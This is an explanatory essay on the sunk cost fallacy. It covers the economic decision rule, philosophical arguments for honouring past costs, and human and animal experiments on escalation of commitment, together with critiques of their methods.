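# The sunk cost fallacy: evidence, rational exceptions and decisions about AI projects

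## When past spending should and should not count

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has already spent and cannot get back. Economics textbooks teach that it should not affect the next decision. In 1980, the economist Richard Thaler gave the best-known example of people letting it do so. As Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell retell it in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (2020), somebody who has bought a $40 ticket to a basketball game drives for miles through a snowstorm just because they paid for the ticket. The $40 is gone whether they drive or stay at home, and having spent it doesn't make the roads safer or the game better.

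In a recollection on the Chicago Booth website, Thaler describes the events behind the example. Thaler and a friend had two free tickets to a game in Buffalo, normally a 75-minute drive from Rochester, but sensibly stayed at home because of a snowstorm. The friend then remarked that they would have gone if they had paid full price.

The friend was predicting what researchers now call the sunk cost effect: the tendency to favour an option more because resources went into it. Ronayne and colleagues define it by comparing probabilities. A person chooses between X and Y after sinking an amount *r* into X. They show the effect if

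P(choose X, given *r* spent) > P(choose X, given nothing spent).

A choice shows a sunk cost effect only if the past spending leaves the value of both options unchanged. Someone who has spent years learning the violin gets more out of playing it, so choosing to play tonight is not a sunk cost effect. The sunk cost fallacy is a sunk cost effect that is also a mistake, because the past spending gives no good reason for the choice. An experimenter can observe the effect directly, but calling it a fallacy requires an argument about reasons.

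Two older names are still in use. "Escalation of commitment", which means putting more resources into a course of action after bad news about it, dates from a 1976 study by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw. Biologists use the term "Concorde fallacy", which Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle named that same year after the supersonic airliner whose backers kept paying for it once they knew it would not be profitable.

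### The rule for continuing

Suppose a project will pay *V* if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and that its chance of success is *p*. Finishing it will cost a further *C*. Stopping now would recover a salvage value *R*, which is whatever the equipment, land or software would fetch. Stopping would also free the remaining money and staff for other work, and the best of that work would bring a net gain of *A*, the opportunity cost of going on. It makes sense to continue if

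*pV* − *C* > *R* + *A*.

The comparison leaves out the amount already spent, *S*, because it cancels. If it were included, continuing would be worth *pV* − *C* − *S* and stopping would be worth *R* + *A* − *S*, so the difference between them would be the same however large *S* was. Salvage value does not cancel, because the manager receives it only by stopping. A manager who treats a resaleable machine as "sunk" therefore leaves out one cost of continuing, the money the machine could be sold for.

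In an invented example, a firm has spent 9 million of a project's 10 million budget. Success would pay 5 million. Stopping would recover 0.2 million, and the remaining 1 million has no better use, so *A* is zero.

| Chance of success | Continue (*pV* − *C*) | Stop (*R* + *A*) | Same totals after subtracting the 9 million spent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 million | 0.2 million | −8.5 million against −8.8 million | Continue |
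| 20% | 0 | 0.2 million | −9.0 million against −8.8 million | Stop |

The two options break even at a 24% chance. Subtracting the 9 million makes every figure look dreadful and changes neither verdict.

At the outset, with the same 30% chance of success, the project was worth 1.5 million minus 10 million, or minus 8.5 million. The firm should never have started it, since even certain success would have lost 5 million. Yet at 30% the firm is now right to finish, because finishing leaves it 0.3 million better off than stopping. Spending a last million on a project that should never have begun is therefore not necessarily a fallacy. The earlier spending reduced the remaining cost from 10 million to 1 million, and a low remaining cost is a good reason to continue.

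People can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a project worth finishing because of what they have already spent. Psychologists call this a reverse sunk cost effect. In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, the philosopher Ryan Doody describes someone who buys an old house to renovate and resell, but then prices fall and the sale will no longer cover the total outlay. People in this position feel pressure to sell the house as it stands, even where they would have finished the work had the house been a gift. In the invented project, a board would make this mistake if it stopped at a 30% chance of success on the grounds that no one should spend 10 million on something worth 5 million at most.

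The decision then depends on the estimates. If the last stage would cost more than 1.3 million instead of 1 million, the firm should stop even at 30%. A firm that has overrun its budget before has some reason to expect that it will again.

### Past spending as a clue to what comes next

The simplest way for past spending to matter is through its effects or what it helps predict, and economists need not object to this. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, separates such cases from the contested ones. Someone considering less demanding work should take their large mortgage into account, but only because the bank will pursue them if they stop paying. Someone starting a diet should remember how their earlier diets went, but only because that helps predict how this one will go.

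McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that much of what passes for the fallacy can be rational, because sunk costs carry information, because a reputation is at stake, or because money and time are limited.

What a team learns from past spending can favor either continuing or stopping. Suppose a prize certainly lies under one of ten equally likely sites. A team that has dug nine empty holes knows the prize is under the tenth, and should dig. Now suppose there was initially only an even chance that the prize existed. After nine empty holes, that chance has fallen to about 9%, and whether the tenth hole is worth digging depends on what it costs. In both cases, the earlier digging matters because it changes *p*. Once the estimate of *p* accounts for the nine holes, giving them further weight counts the same fact twice. One check is to imagine a newcomer who inherits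 the project free of charge, along with all its files. If the newcomer would stop, the existing team has no informational reason to continue.

Limited funds affect the rule through *A*. A firm with only 1 million left cannot start a rival project that needs 10 million, however good, so its best alternative use for the money may be poor. If it continues its current project for that reason, it is responding to how much money it has now, although to outsiders it looks unable to let go of what it has spent. If it had lost the same 9 million in a fire instead of spending it, it would have the same few alternatives and should make the same choice.

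People often forget exactly why they began a project. If they are generally careful with money, having spent a great deal on it is evidence that it looked good at the time, and this can stand in for the reasons they have forgotten. Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely built a model on this idea in 2011 and tested it in an experiment. Subjects tended to be less willing to continue the more they had already spent, but when the experiment limited what they could remember, they showed the ordinary sunk cost effect instead. Doody thinks the model has several theoretical and empirical problems. Even where it applies, heavy spending shows at most that the project looked good before the bad news arrived. That evidence is of no use to someone who kept notes, and of little use to someone whose reason for stopping is something they have learned since.

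Reputation has the best experimental support of these defences. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) report three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and exclusion rules fixed in advance. They recruited 3,888 people online and analysed data from the 2,620 who passed comprehension checks.

In the first experiment, participants read about a chief executive who had completed 90% of a product's development when a competitor launched a better one. Half read that the executive finished the product anyway, and half read that the executive abandoned it. Participants rated the executive who finished about 0.4 of a standard deviation higher on both integrity and benevolence. The difference in rated ability was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. In the second experiment, observers learned which choice another player had supposedly made in the same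 scenario, then decided how much of a small sum to entrust to that player. On average, they sent 60% of it to players who had chosen to finish the product and 47% to players who had not, a difference Dorison and colleagues report as 29% more.

In the third experiment, participants chose for themselves whether to escalate and then decided how much entrusted money to give back. Those who escalated returned 35%, compared with 31% for the others. Because the choice was not assigned, the result cannot show that escalating makes people more honest. People who escalate may differ from those who do not. But the correlation is enough for an observer looking for a trustworthy partner.

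People were no more likely to escalate when the other player could see their choice, which fits poorly with the idea that they escalate in order to be seen doing it. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people have internalised how others will judge them. That is plausible, but the same result would appear if reputation had little to do with why they escalate. The stakes were also small, and nobody played the game repeatedly.

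Suppose the effect does carry over to real projects. The economist John Quiggin, commenting on the philosopher Brian Weatherson's blog post *Sunk Costs* (2004), argued that a cost that buys a reputation is not really sunk. The trust is a future benefit, so it belongs on the left of the inequality with the other benefits of continuing. In the invented project at a 20% chance, it would have to be worth more than 0.2 million to justify finishing. The manager who continues may also gain the trust while the owners bear the loss. Weatherson worried about relying on a policy of continuing for the sake of reputation at all. It reminded him of the game of Chicken, in which a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. That becomes a very bad strategy when circumstances change. Dorison and colleagues do not recommend escalation either. They want organisations in which people can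 back out of a failing project without losing standing.

Robert Nozick proposed another use for the tendency in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). People who know they hate to waste a ticket can buy an expensive gym membership or a seat at the opera so that they will go even when they feel lazy. This is sound advice for people with that disposition. But David Ramsay Steele objected in 1996 that it shows only that the disposition is useful, not that having paid for the ticket is a reason to go once the evening arrives. Doody endorses this criticism in outline. The disposition can also do harm, since it will keep the same people going to a gym that is injuring their backs.

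### Past spending as a reason in itself

Some philosophers go further and argue that a past cost can give a reason to continue even when it predicts nothing and changes no future result.

Standard decision theory does not rule this out, as Kauppinen points out. Suppose someone has paid $120 to see one band and is then given a free ticket to see another band they like much more on the same night. On the textbook view, going to the first concert because of the $120 is irrational. But expected utility theory requires only that preferences be coherent, and this person might coherently prefer "the first band, with my ticket used" to "the second band, with my ticket wasted". Doody notes that the choice does appear to violate separability, the principle that the choice at any point in a decision tree should be the one a person would make if the tree began at that point. The dispute is therefore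 about whether the history behind a choice can be worth caring about.

Thomas Kelly argued in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) that past spending can count. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes his observation that if others have made great sacrifices for some valuable goal, one might well prefer that those sacrifices "not be in vain". A later success can make the sacrifices part of how the goal was achieved, even though nobody can undo them. People who say this sort of thing about wars usually understand that the dead won't come back, so their wish for a later success doesn't seem to be a mistake in reasoning.

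The wish to redeem past sacrifices has limits as a reason to continue, because only success redeems them. If redeeming them is worth *M*, then *M* is added to the payoff and the test becomes *p*(*V* + *M*) − *C* > *R* + *A*. In the invented project, *M* has to exceed 1 million to make finishing worthwhile at a 20% chance of success, and 55 million at a 2% chance. Respect for past sacrifice can settle a close call, but it gives very little support to a project that is nearly certain to fail. Letting *M* grow is also dangerous. If each new loss is one more sacrifice to redeem, every failure strengthens the case for another attempt, and ending a losing war would become harder to justify the longer it went on.

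Weatherson found Kelly's idea interesting but wanted a fuller account of which past actions deserve redeeming. His example was the Boston Red Sox, who in 2002 kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear that he would not justify his $5 million salary. Signing Clark does not seem like the kind of action that deserves redeeming.

Kauppinen argues that a past investment is truly sunk if and only if nothing the person can do now or later will make a noteworthy difference to its value *for them*. This is narrower than the economist's definition, which covers any resources that can't be recovered. Kauppinen gives the example of Jerry, a lawyer who almost destroyed his life through addiction in his twenties and now has two job offers. The jobs are equally worthwhile, and he would be equally happy and successful in either, but in one he would work with young people who have drug and alcohol problems.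 Taking that job would make his worst years the source of something good, and Kauppinen thinks this gives Jerry a reason of self-interest to prefer it, even if he were to forget those years entirely. Later events can change the significance of earlier ones without changing what happened, just as the events of 1618 became the start of the Thirty Years War because of what followed.

The intuition about Jerry is strong, but Kauppinen has made everything else equal, so the case supports using the past as a tie-breaker. It leaves open how much future good Jerry should give up for the sake of the past. It also gives the concertgoer no reason to use the $120 ticket, because using it would not make buying it a better investment. Kauppinen therefore agrees with the economists that the money is sunk and that the person should hear the band they prefer.

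Doody tries to defend the ticket holder. He starts from the claim that people feel the pull of sunk costs in some cases but not in others. Someone who bought an opera ticket and no longer wants to go feels they ought to go anyway. Someone who was accidentally given the same ticket instead of a $100 bill in their change has lost just as much money but feels no such obligation. A camper who rented an expensive raincoat also feels no urge to wear it in sunshine.

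Doody explains the pattern by what he calls diachronic misfortune, which a person suffers when their series of decisions leads to an outcome that is worse, by their own standards, than one they could have reached by deciding differently. Buying the ticket and then staying at home reveals the misfortune, while going to the opera hides it because the evening appears to have gone to plan. Wearing the raincoat hides nothing, because everyone can see the weather. The accidental ticket was never part of a plan, so its holder has no failed plan to hide. Doody also predicts that the pull would vanish in a blizzard so severe that no one would believe the ticket holder really wanted to go.

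Doody traces the desire to hide such things to humans' dependence on cooperation. People look for partners who are predictable and usually succeed, so those who kept up a flattering and believable story about themselves did better. Over time, in his account, people came to want such a story for its own sake, much as they enjoy sweetness in a drink that contains no sugar. He argues that this desire is not unreasonable and that it gives a person who has it a reason to go to the opera.

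Doody considers an objection to his own argument. Suppose that opera tickets exploded if they went unused. Everyone who had bought one would rightly go, but to avoid the explosion and not because they had paid. The wish to save face might likewise be a separate motive from honouring the sunk cost. Doody replies that saving face is much more closely linked to the sunk cost than avoiding an explosion is. One can easily imagine a ticket that does not explode, but not an unused, deliberately bought ticket that fails to reveal a misfortune. If critics still insist that saving face is a separate motive, he says, then hardly anyone ever honours sunk costs in the narrow sense, and the fallacy is too rare to matter much.

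This works better as an account of why people go to the opera than as advice about projects. The benefit Doody identifies comes from concealing that a plan went wrong, but investors, colleagues and voters usually need to know that it did. The desire can also be reasonable and still matter very little compared with a dangerous drive or a million in further spending. Doody concedes that honouring sunk costs is irrational for someone whose primary aim is to make as much money as possible, and he agrees with the textbooks on business decisions of that kind.

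## Experiments on people

Experimenters have looked for the sunk cost effect in two sorts of choice. In a progress decision, someone decides whether to put more into an unfinished project, such as a half-built aircraft. In a utilization decision, someone has already paid in full and only decides whether to use what they bought, such as a theatre ticket. Progress decisions are harder to interpret because a project that has had more money spent on it is usually closer to completion, and so cheaper to finish. An experiment on an unfinished project therefore isolates the effect of past spending only if it holds the remaining cost and the chance of success constant.

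### The plane, the theatre and the ski trips

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer reported ten experiments, nine of them questionnaires for students. In the best-known experiment, students imagined running an airline company whose $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar was 90% complete when a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the rest of the money to finish the plane. Other students read that the company had spent nothing so far and that an employee proposed using its last $1 million to build such a plane, even though a rival was already selling the better one. Only 10 of 60 agreed.

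The two groups differed in more than past spending. One could complete a nearly finished plane for $1 million, while the other would start from nothing. Arkes and Blumer worried that students might expect a $1 million plane to be shoddy, so they ran the second version again with a budget of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But this also made the remaining cost ten times larger. No version offered a plane that was 90% finished and had cost the company nothing, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of past spending from the appeal of a cheap last step.

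The theatre experiment used real purchases. Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at Ohio University's theatre to pay the full $15, $2 less or $7 less. They dropped six people who were buying as couples and counted the tickets that the other 54 used. In the first half of the season, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly in the second half.

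The first-half result is fragile. Both comparisons were significant on one-tailed tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction, but neither would have been on the more usual two-tailed test. The larger discount also had no more effect than the smaller one. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, add that the price may have signalled quality. Someone who unexpectedly gets a discount may suspect that the plays aren't very good.

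For the ski question, students imagined that they had bought a $100 trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, then found that both were on the same weekend. In the scenario, they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more and could not get a refund for either trip. Even so, 33 of 61 chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer took this as evidence of a sunk cost effect, because on the textbook view everyone should have chosen Wisconsin.

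Arkes and Blumer's own later experiments undermine that reading. In a version where a radio station gave the student both trips for free, 44 of 86 students (51%) still chose the $100 Michigan trip, compared with 54% when they had paid. Students may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip, despite being told that they would prefer the other. The original 54% was also unstable, since only 61 of another 181 students (34%) chose Michigan in the paid version.

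### Staw's investment task

Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, had business students play an executive at a company with two divisions. Half of them chose which division should receive $10 million for research, then learned whether it had done well or badly. The other half read that someone else had made that choice, and how the division had done. Everyone then divided a further $20 million between the divisions. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave the same division an average of about $13 million. The average in each of the other three groups was between about $8 million and $9.5 million.

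A struggling division may need more money, so giving it more is not necessarily a mistake. The more informative result is that students who had chosen the division themselves gave it more than students who read the same bad news about somebody else's choice. The company had already spent $10 million in every group, and the groups differed in who had decided to spend it. The task therefore measures the effect of responsibility for a failing decision more directly than the effect of a sunk cost.

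Attempts to repeat the result have had limited success. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) got mixed results from two experiments, the first of which gave no evidence that the effect was stable over time. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's claim about responsibility.

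Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, rebuilt Staw's task using the standard methods of experimental economics. Their subjects reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the first investment themselves. This is consistent with an effect of responsibility under particular conditions, but it doesn't support the common summary of Staw's experiment, that people generally put more money into their own failures.

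### Real effort and real money

Ronayne and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They paid people online to count letters in blocks of Latin words, and those who scored at least 6 out of 10 earned a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $10. The experimenters then unexpectedly offered to swap it for a ticket with a 20% chance of the same prize. Of the 268 people who had earned the worse ticket, 62 (23%) kept it.

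Some people are reluctant to give up anything they own, which economists call the endowment effect. To measure this separately, Ronayne and colleagues simply gave the worse ticket to another 197 people, and 14 of them (7%) refused to swap it for the better one. When another 25 people could choose either ticket from the start, none chose the worse one. That group is too small to rule out some confusion about the odds, but random assignment should have spread confused people evenly between the two larger groups.

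Selection is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. Only people who passed the counting task faced the choice, and they may have differed from those who failed, but 268 of the 306 people who took the task passed. Even if all 38 who failed would have accepted the better ticket, 62 of the 306, or 20%, would have refused it, still almost three times the share in the other group. Pride in a good performance is also an unlikely explanation, since people with higher scores were less likely to keep the worse ticket. The past effort gave no good reason to prefer half the chance of the same prize, so the result is evidence of a fallacy as well as an effect.

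Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a larger experiment. Their 1,806 participants earned money in a memory game, then paid $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50 to enter a second game, in which they earned more by counting zeros. Everyone knew that the price was random and so unrelated to the quality of the game. They could stop at any time, and the pay per round fell as they went on. Participants played for nearly 14 minutes on average, and those who had paid $2.50 played for 1.1 minutes longer than those who had paid $0.50. This difference is 0.09 of a standard deviation, with a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.05. It is small given that the $2 gap in price was more than participants could typically have earned elsewhere in those 14 minutes.

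The same team also ran an experiment on YouTube, with 410 people who had installed a browser extension for another study. The extension made the button for skipping ads appear immediately, after the usual 5 seconds, or after 10 seconds. Across 11,328 videos, the 10-second delay added 6.8 seconds of advertising compared with no delay. If people treated that time as an investment, they should have watched more of the video, but they watched 1.9 seconds less on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were also 5.2 percentage points more likely to leave before the video began.

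Those departures make the YouTube result harder to interpret. While an advertisement is running, the rest of the wait is a future cost, and leaving to avoid it is ordinary behaviour. Looking only at people who stayed would introduce selection bias, because those willing to sit through a longer advertisement are probably keener on the video. The experiment is stronger evidence that making viewers wait is a poor way to keep them than that people ignore sunk costs.

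Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) reported a far larger effect for mental effort in *Throwing good effort after bad*. Participants saw a project with a 40%, 50% or 60% chance of success and decided whether to work on it by solving an arithmetic problem. Some projects then required a second problem. Participants were again told the difficulty and the chance of success, and could continue or give up. In a laboratory sample of 36, the odds of continuing after an easy first problem were about 4.5 times the odds of taking on a comparable new project. In an online sample of 89, they were about 8 times as high.

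Selection is a serious problem here. Participants reached the second choice only if they agreed to the first, so the second choices came disproportionately from people who were more willing to do arithmetic, and from times when they were more willing than usual. The statistical model allowed for general differences between participants, but not for someone being more alert or motivated on one trial than on another.

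People already at the second stage also had a good forward-looking reason to continue. They had only one problem left to solve, whereas a new project offered the same possible reward and had a two-thirds chance of requiring two problems.

Bogdanov and colleagues also compared people who had solved a hard first problem with people who had solved an easy one, which avoids that second difficulty. They found no overall difference in willingness to continue. People who had solved a hard problem were more willing to continue only when the next problem was hard too. Bogdanov and colleagues interpret this as a sunk cost effect that grows with the effort spent, but selection would produce the same pattern, because everyone in the hard-problem group had just agreed to a hard problem. They also mention that solving one hard problem may have made participants more confident about another. Assigning the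 first problem instead of offering it would remove the selection.

### How large the effect is

A meta-analysis of studies from 1976 to 2013 combined about 100 effect sizes and found an average effect of about half a standard deviation. The average was 0.58 for utilization decisions and 0.44 for progress decisions, a difference that could be due to chance. A clearer difference was that a longer delay after payment weakened the effect in utilization decisions, as the theatre experiment would suggest, but strengthened it in progress decisions. Longer projects also take more time and effort, so the money spent may not be the only reason the effect grew in progress decisions.

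The average effect for progress decisions is at best an upper bound on the effect of past spending alone, because many of those experiments share the radar plane experiment's flaw, and combining them doesn't remove it. Most of the studies also used imaginary scenarios, although the few with other designs did not show consistently smaller effects.

Field experiments have mostly found no sunk cost effect on how much people use things they have paid for. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues list null results for water purification, mosquito nets and university tutorials, where people who had paid more did not use them more. Many studies in this literature have only 100 to 500 participants, too few to detect an effect as small as 0.09 of a standard deviation. The null results are therefore stronger evidence against an effect as large as the one in the meta-analysis than against any effect at all.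 The evidence as a whole suggests that the effect exists, can be substantial when the link between effort and reward is vivid, as in the lottery experiment, and is often too small to notice in ordinary use.

### Why people might do it

Arkes and Blumer attribute the sunk cost effect to people's desire not to appear wasteful. If so, people should favor the more expensive of two items even when they gain nothing by using it. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine having two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and being able to eat only one. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 one. Because the dinners were the same, students gave up nothing by choosing the $5 one, so the result shows that past spending can break a tie, but not that people will give something up because of it.

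Waste aversion can also stop people from spending when a new purchase would make an earlier one look like a waste. In another scenario, a printing firm had just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new press when a bankrupt competitor offered it a better press for $10,000. Among students whose firm had bought trucks, 49 of 64 would take the offer, compared with 43 of 81 among those whose firm had bought a press.

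Staw explained escalation as self-justification, meaning that people keep investing to show themselves or others that their first decision was sound. If so, escalation should be strongest among people who made a decision that failed, and weak or absent among everyone else. The mixed replications of his task count against this explanation. The plane scenario does too, because 37 of 58 students still wanted to finish the project when the company was described in the third person. That was fewer than when students imagined being the company's president, but these 58 had no decision to defend. Self-justification also doesn't explain the lottery result, since the people who kept the worse ticket had not made a bad choice earlier.

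Thaler's explanation comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. In this theory, each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loss of *x* feels as bad as √*x*, that driving through a snowstorm feels as bad as losing 9, and that watching the game gives 3 units of pleasure. Someone with a free ticket is indifferent, because 3 − √9 = 0. Someone who paid 16 feels −√16 = −4 if they stay at home and 3 − √(9 + 16) = −2 if they go. They go because the storm adds less pain on top of an existing loss than it would on its own.

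The same curve predicts that people who are already losing will gamble to get back to where they started, which could explain why they keep putting money into failing projects. But it doesn't explain the lottery experiment well. Someone trying to recover a loss should want the ticket with twice the chance of winning, yet some participants kept the worse one. Waste aversion is a better explanation, because giving up a ticket can feel like wasting the work done to earn it.

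Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested a related prediction. If people mainly dislike earning less than they expect, a price rise should matter only when it pushes their earnings below that expected level. They set the prices in the counting game so that the step from $1.50 to $2.50 would push earnings below it, but the step from $0.50 to $1.50 would not. The effects of the two steps did not differ significantly, but the overall effect was so small that the test had little power to detect a difference.

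### Attempts to reduce it

Knowing that sunk costs should be ignored seems to help little. Arkes and Blumer had a professor hand out the ski question in class to 61 economics students who had covered sunk costs in their textbook and lectures that term. Twenty chose the more expensive trip, compared with 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics and 19 of 59 who had. The question is a poor measure of the lectures' effect, because students chose the more expensive trip about as often when both trips were free. But the meta-analysis also found no significant benefit from familiarity with economics for either kind of decision.

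Habits of thought may matter more than knowing the rule. In the lottery experiment, people who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were less likely to keep the worse ticket. People who scored one standard deviation higher had an 11 or 12 percentage point lower chance of keeping it. Białek and colleagues found no such relationship in Staw's task, but they had found no escalation there to explain. Neither study tried to improve anyone's reasoning, so neither shows that training would work.

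Another proposal was to hold managers accountable for how they reach a decision, not just for its outcome. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation strategies*, compared several techniques and reported that people escalated less under this kind of accountability. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) could not reproduce the result with materials as close as possible to the originals. They tried again with a stronger form of accountability, and the replication failed overall.

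Staw and Jerry Ross also advised firms to hand a failing project to someone who had not started it, and to reassure the original manager that the first decision had been reasonable. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tried both ideas on 123 employees of an engineering firm, all with managerial experience. In their scenario, a sales campaign had used $60,000 of its $100,000 budget and would probably fail. Spending the remaining $40,000 gave a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000. The sensible choice was to stop, because the expected return was only $20,000. Half the employees imagined having approved the campaign themselves, and half inheriting it from a predecessor. They were also told that the original judgement had been either good or poor.

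| Number who chose to continue | Reassuring feedback | Blaming feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the campaign | 21 of 31 | 9 of 29 |
| Inherited the campaign | 11 of 28 | 15 of 30 |

Overall, managers who had inherited the project were nearly as likely to continue it (26 of 58) as those who had approved it (30 of 60). Newcomers were less likely to continue than original managers who had been reassured, but not less likely than original managers who had been blamed. Reassurance made the managers who had approved the project more willing to continue, although it was supposed to free them to stop.

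Neither self-justification nor prospect theory easily explains this result. Self-justification suggests that managers under attack should try hardest to prove themselves right. Prospect theory suggests that the blaming version should have encouraged risk-taking, because it described the choice in terms of losses. However, the feedback and the wording changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

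Barton and colleagues concluded that firms might do better to keep the original manager and stress how badly things had gone. But managers who expect blame may hide bad news, and the experiment could not test this because every participant received accurate figures.

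## Animals, markets and large projects

In an experiment, a researcher can decide at random who pays more for a ticket or works harder for a prize. Outside the laboratory, people and animals choose how much to invest, and those who invest more often have better reasons to carry on. For example, a basketball team that spends heavily on a player probably thinks highly of him. If it keeps playing him after a poor season, the reason may be the money already spent or the good opinion that led the team to spend it. The same selection problem arose in the arithmetic experiment, and the strength of a field study's evidence on sunk costs depends on how well the study deals with it.

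### Parents and wasps

Biologists began discussing sunk costs while trying to explain why one parent deserts its young more readily than the other. In 1972, Robert Trivers argued that a female has put more into an egg than a male has put into sperm, so she stands to lose more and is less likely to leave. Dawkins and Carlisle explained in 1976 that this was a mistake, because what she has put into the egg is gone whether she stays or leaves. Each parent should compare how many surviving offspring the present young will add with how many it could add by leaving to breed again. They likened Trivers's reasoning to the British government's case for spending more on Concorde, but Coleman and Gross (1991) credit the phrase "Concorde fallacy" to later papers by Weatherhead and by Dawkins and Jane Brockmann.

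Trivers's conclusion can still hold after the correction. Sargent and Gross point out in *Parental investment decision rules and the Concorde fallacy* that past investment and expected benefits are necessarily correlated if reproducing now reduces a parent's future reproduction. A bird that has worn herself out feeding one brood will probably raise fewer young next year, so her earlier effort has lowered *A*, the value of her best alternative. She should therefore defend that brood harder, and an observer cannot easily tell whether she is responding to her past effort or her future prospects. Kokko and Jennions note that biologists can restate Trivers's argument in terms of the number of offspring a parent can still expect, if past investment affects that number.

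In 1980, Dawkins and Brockmann asked whether digger wasps commit the sunk cost fallacy. A female digs a burrow, stocks it with paralysed katydids (insects related to crickets) and lays an egg there. Sometimes two females stock the same burrow, and they fight when they meet. The winner gets everything inside, no matter who caught it, so both stand to gain the same amount. Yet the wasp that has invested less is more likely to give up, according to Fagerström's summary in *Maternal Investment, Female Rivalry, and a Fallacy* (1982).

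The wasps' behaviour makes sense if a wasp can keep track of how many katydids she has brought but cannot count those in the burrow. Suppose two wasps are fighting over a burrow that holds five katydids, four brought by the first wasp and one by the second. If each expects a rival to have brought two, the first will value the burrow at six katydids and the second at three. Both estimates are reasonable given what each wasp knows. Dawkins and Brockmann suggested that fighting according to one's own investment might be the best rule available to an animal with a wasp's senses.

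### Waiting for a reward

Sweis and colleagues reported in 2018 that mice, rats and people were all sensitive to sunk costs in closely matched tasks. Mice and rats ran around a ring of four "restaurants", each serving a different flavour of food. When they arrived at one, the pitch of a tone indicated how long they would have to wait, from 1 to 30 seconds. *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* (Kazinka, MacDonald and Redish, 2021) describes the human version, in which people had 30 minutes to collect four-second video clips and a download bar showed the wait. Subjects could skip an offer or accept it, and the countdown began only when they accepted. They could still quit during the countdown, and waiting for one reward left less time to collect others.

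The main comparison was between subjects that had the same time left to wait but had already waited for different lengths of time. For example, a rat has 10 seconds left after waiting 5 seconds of a 15-second offer or 15 seconds of a 25-second offer. In all three species, subjects that had already waited longer were less likely to quit.

Ott, Masset and colleagues (2021), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, objected that the two groups differ in more than how long they have waited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rat is willing to wait up to 18 seconds on half its visits and up to 30 seconds on the other half. It accepts a 15-second offer on every visit, but accepts a 25-second offer only when its limit is 30. Suppose also that its limit has fallen by 10 seconds by the time 10 seconds of the wait remain. If the limit started at 18, the rat is now willing to wait only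 8 more seconds and quits. If it started at 30, the rat is willing to wait 20 more and stays. The rat therefore quits half of the 15-second waits and none of the 25-second waits, although it ignores the time already spent.

Ott and colleagues showed the same thing with a simulation of a million trials. The simulated agent's willingness to wait varied from trial to trial around 18 seconds and drifted at random during each wait. The agent quit when its willingness fell below the time remaining. Its decisions didn't depend on the time it had already spent, but they reproduced the pattern in the animal data.

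The original team replied in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (Redish, Abram and colleagues, 2022). They made the simulated agents accept every offer, which should have weakened the selection, but the pattern was at least as strong as before. They also argued that the model has sunk costs built in, because the threshold for quitting falls as the agent waits.

Neither objection is convincing. The threshold is the time remaining, which is what a forward-looking agent should consider. Making agents accept every offer doesn't remove selection, because an agent that is willing to wait 18 seconds but has to accept a 25-second offer will usually quit almost at once. Much of the selection therefore moves from the offer to the start of the wait. Ott and colleagues had already pointed out that agents whose willingness to wait drops during the wait also leave the sample.

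The reply is stronger where it compares the model with individual animals. Redish and colleagues measured how consistently each of 208 mice and 46 rats accepted or skipped offers, and from this estimated how much each animal's willingness to wait varied. With the variation fixed at that estimate, the model could match an animal's apparent sensitivity to sunk costs only by mispredicting how much a longer wait reduced the animal's chance of finishing. This counts against Ott and colleagues' simple model, but another model in which motivation changes might fit better.

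Redish and colleagues also found that the pattern was concentrated in offers longer than a subject would usually accept. They think subjects were struggling over whether to correct a bad decision. Selection would produce the same result, because an animal that accepts an unusually long wait probably wants the reward more than usual. Kazinka and colleagues' finding that the pattern disappeared in people who had to watch for a button changing colour is harder to explain by selection. However, distraction may also have made those people reconsider less often. An experiment could settle the question by making animals wait for a randomly chosen time, with no chance to refuse, and letting them quit only when 10 seconds remained.

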